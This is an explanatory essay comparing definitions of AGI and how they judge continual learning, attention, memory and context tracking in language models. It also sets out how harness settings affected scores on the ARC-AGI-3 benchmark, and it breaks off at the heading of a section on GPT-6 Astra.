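# Criteria for general intelligence: judging continual learning, prioritisation, memory and context tracking in AI systems

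## What the criteria are and how today's systems learn and remember

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities. Definitions differ, but many list properties that a system must have to count as general. Judging an actual system requires deciding which properties would make an AI general and which of those current systems lack. Five of the properties concern learning and memory in a broad sense, and all five are familiar from ordinary work.

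- It keeps learning. One bookkeeper is quicker and makes fewer mistakes in her sixth month than in her first, and still knows everything she knew on arrival. Another asks the same questions about the filing system in June as in January.
- It picks out what matters. A triage nurse with a page of notes goes straight to the line about chest pain. A colleague reads every line with equal care while the patient waits.
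- It learns in several ways. An apprentice cook picks up a sauce from the recipe, from watching the chef, or from the plates that come back half full. Another can follow a written recipe, but demonstrations and complaints make no difference to him.
- It retrieves what it has learned. A pharmacist sees a prescription and remembers a warning from a course two years ago. Her colleague passed the same course and could answer an exam question on it, yet the warning does not come to mind at the counter.
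- It keeps track of context. A waiter knows which guest cannot eat nuts, and when the guests swap seats he follows the guest. A worse waiter follows the chair.

These properties overlap. In the Google DeepMind framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) define learning as acquiring new knowledge, skills or understanding, and memory as storing and retrieving information over time. They acknowledge that testers may struggle to separate the two, and suggest looking at how the system failed. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has failed at learning, while one that takes in a fact and later loses it has failed at memory.

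### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the DeepMind framework, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's article. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally called "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and they used Legg's suggestion, though Goertzel did not love it. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues say 2001.

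Learning after creation was part of the idea of AGI almost from the start. The 2007 book, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, describes AGIs as systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them.

Usage has since changed. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally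 accepted test exists. Judging systems one property at a time at least gives the disagreement a definite subject, but it requires some knowledge of how the systems work.

### How developers make a language model

The core of most current general-purpose AI systems is a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

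The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training, which sets a model's weights. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network. The model predicts what comes next, and when it is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network learns grammar, style and many facts. The facts are a by-product, and *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that nobody set out to build an encyclopedia. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

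Developers then fine-tune the trained model by training it further, which changes its weights. They may use a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images, to improve the model in one field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

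Once people start to use the model, its weights normally stay fixed. The model takes in a text, produces a token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps in the same way before they answer, which takes more computation. None of this changes the weights, even when the model works through a hard problem.

One visible result is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's cutoff as April 30, 2026, about four months before its release. Anthropic lists June 2026 for the current Claude models. Information about later events has to reach the model another way. Developers continue to update products after release, by further fine-tuning or by connecting the model to databases of recent facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this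 lets them avoid repeating pre-training. But developers decide when to make these updates, and the model's weights do not change during a conversation.

### The three places where information can sit

Besides the weights, two other places can hold what a system knows. One is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The other is an external store of files, databases or notes outside the model.

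| Place | Who writes to it | How long the information lasts | What a change costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The developer, through training | Until the developer trains a new version | A training run: thousands of dollars for some fine-tuning, hundreds of millions for a leading system from scratch |
| Context window | The user, the model and the surrounding software | For one conversation, or less if the software shortens it | The price of the tokens, which recurs with each message |
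| External store | The model through a tool, the surrounding software, or a person | Until someone edits or deletes it | Next to nothing to write, plus tokens whenever it goes back into the window |

The cost of training a model's weights varies widely with the amount of work involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for training a leading system from scratch. It also cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which is still expensive if the aim is to record one fact.

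A chatbot's context window is filled again before every answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each request contains the whole conversation so far plus the new message, and that the model's reply is added for the next turn. So when a chatbot "remembers" a remark from ten minutes ago, the remark is in its input again. Instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools, documents, images and the model's own reasoning can also take up space in the window. Anthropic compares the window to working memory, the human ability to hold and manipulate the information needed for a current task.

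Current Claude models have a context window of up to a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000. At OpenAI's list price of $10 per million input tokens, sending a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs a dollar each time, or ten cents if the text qualifies for the cached rate. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

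A model can learn within its context window. Given a few examples of a task, it often does the task better, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only until the context ends.

External stores outlast the conversation, but a note in a file affects a model only when its text is in the context window. The harness loads that text. It is the software around a model that feeds it input, runs its tools and determines what carries over from one step to the next. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same thing "scaffolding".) Some harnesses insert notes automatically at the start of a conversation. Others give the model a tool for opening and editing files, or search a large collection and load only the passages that look relevant.

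When the context window is about to overflow, the harness usually uses compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter version. In Anthropic's account, the app holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise the conversation so far, replaces the conversation with the summary, and then delivers the message. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for programmers, calls compaction "lossy by design" and warns that it can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

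In He's worked example, a research assistant built on a Claude model has to compare eight long reviews of animals and other organisms used to study ageing. Each review is about 41,000 tokens long, so reading them all puts some 329,000 tokens into the context window before the assistant writes its comparison. Suppose it finds that the killifish, which lives four to six months, is the shortest-lived vertebrate. Without an external store, that finding is not available in the next session, and the assistant has to find it again by rereading.

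### One fact from Monday to Tuesday

A smaller fact shows the differences more clearly. On Monday a client tells an AI assistant to write dates with the day first and the month in words, as in 7 December 2026, never 12/7/2026. How much of this instruction does the assistant retain on Tuesday?

Monday's conversation does not change the model's weights. They hold general knowledge of date formats from pre-training, including which countries prefer which, but nothing about this client. A developer could fine-tune the model on the client's preference, but that would not be worth doing for a date format. Many customers normally share the same weights, so the developer would have to either impose one client's format on all of them or maintain a separate version of the model. Further training also risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new.

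The context window works better, for a while. The instruction becomes part of the conversation, which the harness sends to the model with every later message, so Monday's reports come out right. If the client reopens that conversation on Tuesday, the harness sends the old text again and the dates are still correct. A new conversation starts without the instruction, so the assistant has to guess. Even in the original conversation, compaction can lose the instruction, possibly by Monday afternoon, if the summary records three finished reports but omits the date rule. Some products reduce this problem. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the Claude apps keep the full chat history available for reference after a summary has replaced it in the window, though the model still has to look there.

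An external store can keep the fact available in a new conversation. Anthropic's tutorial describes nearly this case. A user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts that note into a new conversation before the user's first message. At the Astra price, a twenty-token note adds about two-hundredths of a cent to the cost of a message.

The model can fail at several steps. On Monday it has to recognise that a passing remark is important enough to keep. It then has to write the rule down precisely, because "prefers European dates" would leave the month in doubt. On Tuesday it has to retrieve the right note and apply it to this client's reports without also changing the dates in somebody else's spreadsheet. If a date is wrong on Tuesday, we can't tell from the error alone which step failed.

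In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use "personalization adherence" to mean the ability to tie a rule, preference or correction to a particular setting and apply it "consistently and unprompted over time". They count it as part of long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and retain new information from recent experience. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, 0% for that whole category.

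Whether a note in a file counts as memory is disputed. Stephen Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, thinks it is nothing like human memory. He argues that in people the weights never freeze and learning never stops, so "the model is the memory", while sticky notes and alarm clocks belong to the world outside the head. He attributes the difference to the energy and computing power that training requires, which are too great for AI systems to train all the time. Burnell and colleagues ask what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They doubt that the brain's particular memory mechanisms are a useful guide to AI. By their standard, an assistant that gives the right date after reading it from a note has remembered it.

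The behavioural standard seems more usable for a judge, who can check a date but often cannot inspect a system's internal workings. But it does not settle every question in favour of note-taking. Burnell and colleagues themselves say that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and that a robust system should also acquire and retain new skills over time. *Continual Learning*, an essay responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. A home robot that cannot recall which plants it watered last week lacks storage, but even with a perfect log it may be no better at looking after plants.

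The same goes for the client and her dates. A new employee who gets this correction may well ask about currencies and paper sizes before sending the next report. A model with the note in its context window might make the same connection, as current models often can, but it has to do so again in each new conversation unless it has already written the connection down too.

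## Choosing a list: what the main definitions of AGI require

An assistant that relies on a note to get the client's dates right would satisfy some definitions of AGI but not others, so a judge has to choose a definition before running any tests. Two recent papers divide general intelligence into detailed lists of abilities, both based on research on people. Four other well-known definitions set an overall standard without specifying which abilities a system needs to meet it.

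### A list from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from an inventory of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, because people are the only known example of general intelligence. They consider the theory the best-supported model of human cognition, and note that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals had moved towards it by the 2000s.

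The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables, or factors, behind many test scores. Suppose a thousand people take thirty tests, and a psychologist calculates how closely the scores on each pair of tests correlate. People who are good at repeating strings of digits tend to be good at repeating lists of words, while the link with vocabulary is weaker. The psychologist uses factor analysis to find a small set of factors that would produce this pattern, then names each factor after the tests that depend on it most. A factor that strongly affects scores on digit strings and word lists might be called "short-term memory". The factors usually correlate with one another too, and a further round of analysis can find a broader factor behind them. Charles Spearman proposed such a factor in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one kind of test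 tend to do well on others, and psychologists still call it g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has three layers, with general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, leave out the physical abilities because they want to measure a mind rather than its sensors or limbs. Their ten abilities are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning, visual and auditory processing, working memory,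 and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories.

Three of the ten concern memory:

- Working memory is the ability to "maintain, manipulate, and update information in active attention". A typical task is to take a short list of numbers, add one to the end and reverse the result.
- Long-term memory storage is the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". It covers linking a face to a name, keeping the gist of a story, and reproducing a phone number exactly.
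- Long-term memory retrieval is the "fluency and precision" with which someone gets at what is stored. Fluency means, for example, listing many uses for a pencil in a minute. Precision means avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

The end of a session separates working memory from storage, so tests of storage have to take place in a new session, often after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

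McGrew's table lists storage and retrieval as one ability. Separating them makes sense for language models, which can recall an enormous amount from pre-training but keep nothing from yesterday's conversation, a combination that would be a rare medical condition in a person.

### A list from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (directing thought and action towards a goal). Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail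 at some real tasks that most people can do.

The paper's appendix divides each faculty into parts, and attention has three. Capacity is how much a system can focus on at once. Selective attention is concentrating on what is relevant to the goal, which includes keeping that focus over time, ignoring distractions and shifting focus deliberately. Stimulus-driven attention occurs when something new in the surroundings draws the system's focus. The triage nurse needs selective attention to find the line about chest pain, and stimulus-driven attention to look up when somebody collapses in the waiting room. Burnell and colleagues describe a delicate balance between selective and stimulus-driven attention.

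Learning has six parts:

- forming concepts;
- associating things that occur together;
- learning from rewards and punishments;
- learning by watching others;
- learning a skill through practice;
- learning language, including programming languages.

The apprentice cook uses two of these when he watches the chef and notices the half-full plates. His third source, the recipe, is harder to place because the general definition of learning includes instruction, but instruction has no entry of its own.

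Memory covers facts (semantic memory), particular events (episodic memory) and skills (procedural memory). It also includes two abilities that are easy to overlook, prospective memory and forgetting. Prospective memory is remembering to do something when a cue appears, such as buying milk on reaching the shop. The client's date rule depends on it, because nobody repeats the rule on Tuesday and the new report has to act as the cue. Forgetting, which Burnell and colleagues count as an ability, means removing information that is outdated, wrong or irrelevant. If the client changes her mind and asks for the month first, an assistant that keeps both rules is worse off than one that drops the old rule.

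The executive functions are setting and maintaining goals, planning, holding back habitual responses, switching between tasks or ways of thinking, resolving conflicts between goals or pieces of information, and working memory. For example, an assistant whose training favours the American date format has to hold back that habit every time it writes a date for this client.

### Definitions that set an overall standard

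In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) rejects skill as a measure of intelligence. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet concludes that developers can produce skill by giving a system enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems reach the same level at a new game, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and practised less is more intelligent by this definition.

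Chollet uses people as the reference point because he doubts that any intelligence is general in an absolute sense. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of his paper, therefore treats a system as general when it can learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

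A much more abstract definition comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They had collected more than 70 existing definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they settle on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

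- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a coin-guessing game or chess, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
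- Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its results in all the environments.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it excels at chess, a complicated environment with a tiny weight, and is useless in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher, because it could make some progress in almost every environment.

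The formula does not include learning or memory, but an agent needs both to score well. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has to learn this from experience. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can move up or down and gets a reward whenever its move differs from the one before. An agent must remember its previous move to exploit even this simple pattern.

However, the rule π never changes. The agent learns only by responding differently as the history grows, much as a language model with fixed weights would if its context window had no limit. By this standard, in-context learning fully counts as learning, and the only problem with current systems is that the window fills up.

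Nobody can use the formula as a test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the formula's major downside. Researchers still use the formula as a theoretical reference point. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places human-level AGI on a continuum of machine intelligence that ends with Legg and Hutter's perfect agent.

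*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is closer to practice. It grades a system on performance (how it compares with people at a given task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares this scheme to the standard levels of driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out the thresholds. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso system because it only plays Go.

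*Levels of AGI* focuses on what a system can do rather than the processes behind it. It also requires a general system to perform metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask a person for clarification, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that *Levels of AGI* offers only two degrees of generality, "narrow" and "general". They propose five levels, the last two being mastery of most human cognitive domains and mastery of all of them.

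OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a cruder threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. The charter's definition is harder to dismiss, but it makes the required abilities depend on the labour market. A system could translate separate documents all day without remembering any of them, while a bookkeeper who never got to know her employer's accounts would soon lose her job. Employers can also reorganise work to suit a forgetful system, so it might meet the definition without any improvement in its memory.

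The charter also requires autonomy, which the Hendrycks definition leaves out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

### The five properties in each definition

In the table below, "named" means that the definition lists or explicitly requires the property, even if it uses another term for it. "Implied" means that a system could hardly meet the definition without the property, and "absent" means that a system could meet the definition without it.

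| Definition | Keeps learning | Picks out what matters | Learns in several ways | Retrieves what it has learned | Keeps track of context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Named (long-term memory storage) | Implied (working memory, reasoning) | Implied (storage, reasoning) | Named (long-term memory retrieval) | Named (working memory) |
| Burnell and colleagues | Named (learning, memory) | Named (attention) | Named (six kinds of learning) | Named (memory) | Named (working memory, episodic memory) |
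| Chollet and ARC Prize | Named (acquiring skills) | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Legg and Hutter | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| *Levels of AGI* | Named (learning new skills) | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| OpenAI's charter | Implied, if most paid work needs it | Implied | Absent | Implied | Implied |

The last four rows are open to argument. Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system picks up a skill, and at most implies that the system will still have the skill a month later. Legg and Hutter's definition is marked "implied" for learning in several ways because it covers every environment that a program can describe, including some that reward imitation and others that reward following instructions. A system might satisfy the other three definitions by learning everything from text, if it learned well enough.

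### Where the two lists disagree

The lists by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues each contain ten abilities, but the same behaviour often falls under different headings. Working memory is the clearest case. Hendrycks and colleagues place it beside long-term storage and retrieval. Burnell and colleagues consider the name misleading because the ability consists of manipulating information for a purpose, which takes memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They therefore put it under executive functions. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) use a third arrangement in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*. They liken their heading "persistent state modeling" to working memory, but it includes retaining information from one interaction to the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues would class as storage.

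The choice of heading affects the diagnosis. Consider the case of the waiter who still goes by the chair after the guests swap seats. The Hendrycks list treats this as a failure of memory, which might suggest that he needs more capacity. The DeepMind list treats it as a failure of control, because he remembers that somebody cannot eat nuts but has not updated where that person is sitting. The lists differ less in substance than this suggests, because the Hendrycks definition of working memory includes updating, and the paper links its list-reversing task to a narrow ability that psychologists call attentional control.

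Attention is a more serious difference, because the Hendrycks list has no separate heading for it. The list covers attention indirectly, through that working memory task and through its definition of on-the-spot reasoning as a flexible control of attention. A system that treated every line of a long document as equally important would lose marks on some tasks, but no single score would show why.

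The lists also classify hallucinations differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as a failure of retrieval. The nearest entries on the DeepMind list are under metacognition, and cover judging how likely an answer is to be right and where a piece of information came from. Both approaches seem reasonable, since a pharmacist who confidently gives the wrong warning has failed both to recall the right one and to notice that she was guessing. Speed is one of the ten Hendrycks abilities, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

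The lists classify even the client's date rule differently. The Hendrycks paper places it under memory storage, as a form of associative memory. Under the DeepMind list, the assistant needs episodic memory to recall the conversation and prospective memory to act on the rule. A report that an assistant "failed on memory" could therefore mean several things, so describing the task and the error is more informative.

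### Whether a human list can fit a machine

Human abilities may be the wrong categories for assessing a machine. Chollet raised this objection well before either list existed, calling psychologists' inventories "perhaps overly anthropocentric" and recommending them as inspiration at most. He argues that we can infer a general ability to learn from a person who plays chess well, because nobody is born knowing chess, but not from a chess program. He would also leave out abilities that people build up through experience, such as reading and writing, because they are hard to distinguish from skills. Three of the ten Hendrycks abilities are reading and writing, general knowledge, and mathematics, and developers can supply almost unlimited practice in all three.

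Some researchers have applied factor analysis to AI systems, treating the models as test-takers. Krakauer gathered scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Among the 19 with complete results on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, one factor accounted for 64% of the variation on a similar set of four tests. A second factor seemed to separate deep search for an answer from breadth of recall. If that division is real, ability is structured differently in machines than in people.

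The evidence is limited, though. The 64% comes from four models, too few to confirm a second factor, as Krakauer acknowledges. The 90% is probably inflated, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything and most have learned from overlapping text. Ilić and Gignac, whose study Krakauer cites, found a general factor of about 66% in a much larger sample of 591 models. They thought it reflected achievement more than intelligence, since it resembled accumulated knowledge and there was little sign that it reflected reasoning about new problems. None of Krakauer's five tests requires a model to remember anything from an earlier session, so his analysis cannot show whether long-term storage is a separate ability in machines.

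Factor analysis also detects only differences between test-takers, which limits its use for judging the five properties. Krakauer points out that a test becomes useless for factor analysis once all the leading models score near the top. The same problem arises with people, because nearly every healthy adult remembers on Tuesday what a client said on Monday. Psychologists have data on how much more some people remember than others, but few cases of people who retain nothing, which is how a language model with no external store works. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory can therefore supply a heading for long-term storage, but it is a poor guide to how much a system loses by lacking it.

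Psychologists also disagree about the theory itself. John Horn, one of the three psychologists it is named after, did not accept g, which John Carroll put at the top. Other critics, in Krakauer's summary, say that g merges abilities that ought to stay separate, or that the tests favour analytical reasoning over creative and practical reasoning. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that if each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even if no general ability exists. On this view a factor summarises test results and does not correspond to a part of the mind. Defenders reply that g predicts school and job performance, and that test batteries built independently by different teams produce almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95. This is good evidence that the tests measure something stable, but it does not settle whether they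 measure a single ability. The same doubt can arise about a broad factor such as working memory.

Even a sound theory of human abilities might not apply to machines, because the same test can measure different things in a person and a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as an open question that the theory's success with people cannot answer. A person has to hold six words in mind to recite them backwards, but a language model can draw on the words in its context window for every token it writes, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They do not assume that reasoning tests predict AI performance on many other tests, as they do for people, so they treat a good result only as evidence of abstract reasoning. They also admit that generating a picture is a different process for a computer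 than imagining one is for a person.

Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have some that people lack. Their list already includes one of these machine faculties, the ability to take in text directly without seeing or hearing it. Their main reply to the objection, as with memory, is that the list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. This answers the worry about mechanisms but does not show that these ten headings are the ones that matter.

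Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Also, only a system with limits needs some of the faculties on their list, such as selective attention and forgetting. Selective attention helps when a system cannot attend fully to everything, and forgetting helps when old information interferes with new. Current systems do have such limits, since their accuracy drops as the context window fills.

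The DeepMind list is the better starting point for judging the five properties, because it has an entry for each of them and does not depend on factor analysis. The Hendrycks list is more useful for designing tests because it includes concrete tasks, such as checking a week later whether an assistant still signs off emails the way the user asked. Chollet's warning applies to both lists. If the developer could have trained the system on the tasks, a good score may show only that the developer did so.

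## Deciding what is being judged: the model or the model with its memory and tools

A list of abilities does not specify whether to test the model alone or the model with its memory and tools. On Tuesday, the model alone would fail a test of the client's date format, while the product, which uses the same weights but has saved notes, might well pass.

A judge has three options:

- test the bare model, meaning the weights and a prompt, with no tools or saved notes;
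- put the model in a fixed, neutral harness, the same one for every developer's models;
- test the product as sold, with whatever search, memory and other tools the developer has built in.

The bare model can realistically be judged only on single-step tasks, such as answering an exam question. In tasks with more steps, the model needs a harness to carry anything over from one step to the next. The five properties mostly concern what happens over time, so in practice evaluators usually choose between harnesses.

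### Whole systems and "capability contortions"

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and it may not be possible to separate the parts cleanly. A result for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. They admit that this approach makes the intelligence we attribute to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. At the very least, they say, the people who provide the human baseline should have the same tools as the AI.

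Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of tools. They use "capability contortions" to mean workarounds in which a system's strengths cover for its weaknesses and create a "brittle illusion of general capability". One of their examples is the long context window, into which developers load an entire codebase because the system has no long-term storage. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Another example is search, which compensates for unreliable recall of information in the weights and hides the lack of a lasting memory for private experience. They therefore test memory storage with external tools disabled.

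One of Burnell and colleagues' own examples, a test of historical knowledge with web search switched on, shows the difficulty with their approach. If an assistant looks up when the Congress of Vienna opened, a correct answer shows that it can search. Giving the human participants a search engine makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures searching rather than memory. Switching search off makes it a memory test again, but of a system that no customer uses. A product that looks things up when it is unsure may be more useful than one with better recall.

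The Hendrycks rule is hard to apply to the client's date format. Her preference is not on the web, so web search makes no difference. The tool that matters is the assistant's file of notes, and the rule, which gives internet search as its example of an external tool, doesn't settle whether such a file counts as one. If it does, any system with fixed weights and nowhere else to store information will score zero, so there is no need to run the test. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that workarounds tend to fail on long tasks, but a tester can check for this by running the system for a month.

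A reasonable compromise is for a test of memory to allow stores that the system filled itself and disable those that other people filled. The date of the Congress of Vienna was on the web before the assistant ran. The date rule is in the notes only because the assistant recognised that the client's remark mattered and wrote it down, and that ability is much of what a judge wants to assess. Harnesses that save everything automatically are an intermediate case, because the system can still show that it retrieves the right note but deserves no credit for choosing what to keep.

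### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC-AGI-3 test, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, shows how much the choice of harness can matter. It consists of 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and reserved for tests that ARC Prize runs, and 55 are private and reserved for its competition. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles.

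A player can get through an early level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a replay in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

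For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they received $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. *VISTA* (2026) sets out how an AI's score on a level follows from this:

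$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI took 40, it scores 25%, because the ratio of one half is squared. Using fewer actions than the baseline scores at most 115%, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, with the second given twice the weight of the first, the third three times, and so on. An AI that finishes only the first three levels of a six-level game can get at most 6/21 of the marks, or 29%. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%, and the final result is the average over all the games.

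A score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The average can be this low even though the baseline comes from people, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, while those testers score zero on that level.

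### The July experiment

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on the test, but it was only 7.8%. This puzzled its developers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. They examined its attempts and traced much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

- After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model still received a record of its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh at every turn.
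- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. The model then lost its early moves and observations too.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games in a harness that retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published one score for both changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

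The correct baseline for this comparison is 13.3%, because it comes from the same public games. The better-known 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, which seem to be harder for the model. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% gives an almost fivefold improvement, but it mixes scores from two different sets of games. The mistake is easy to make because The Decoder, a news site, gives 7.8% as the official score in its report on the experiment.

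According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use a common harness, but the same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it retains that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions it was not trained for.

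The official harness has also changed. When Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentioned a revised default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry context forward alongside its action. Scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

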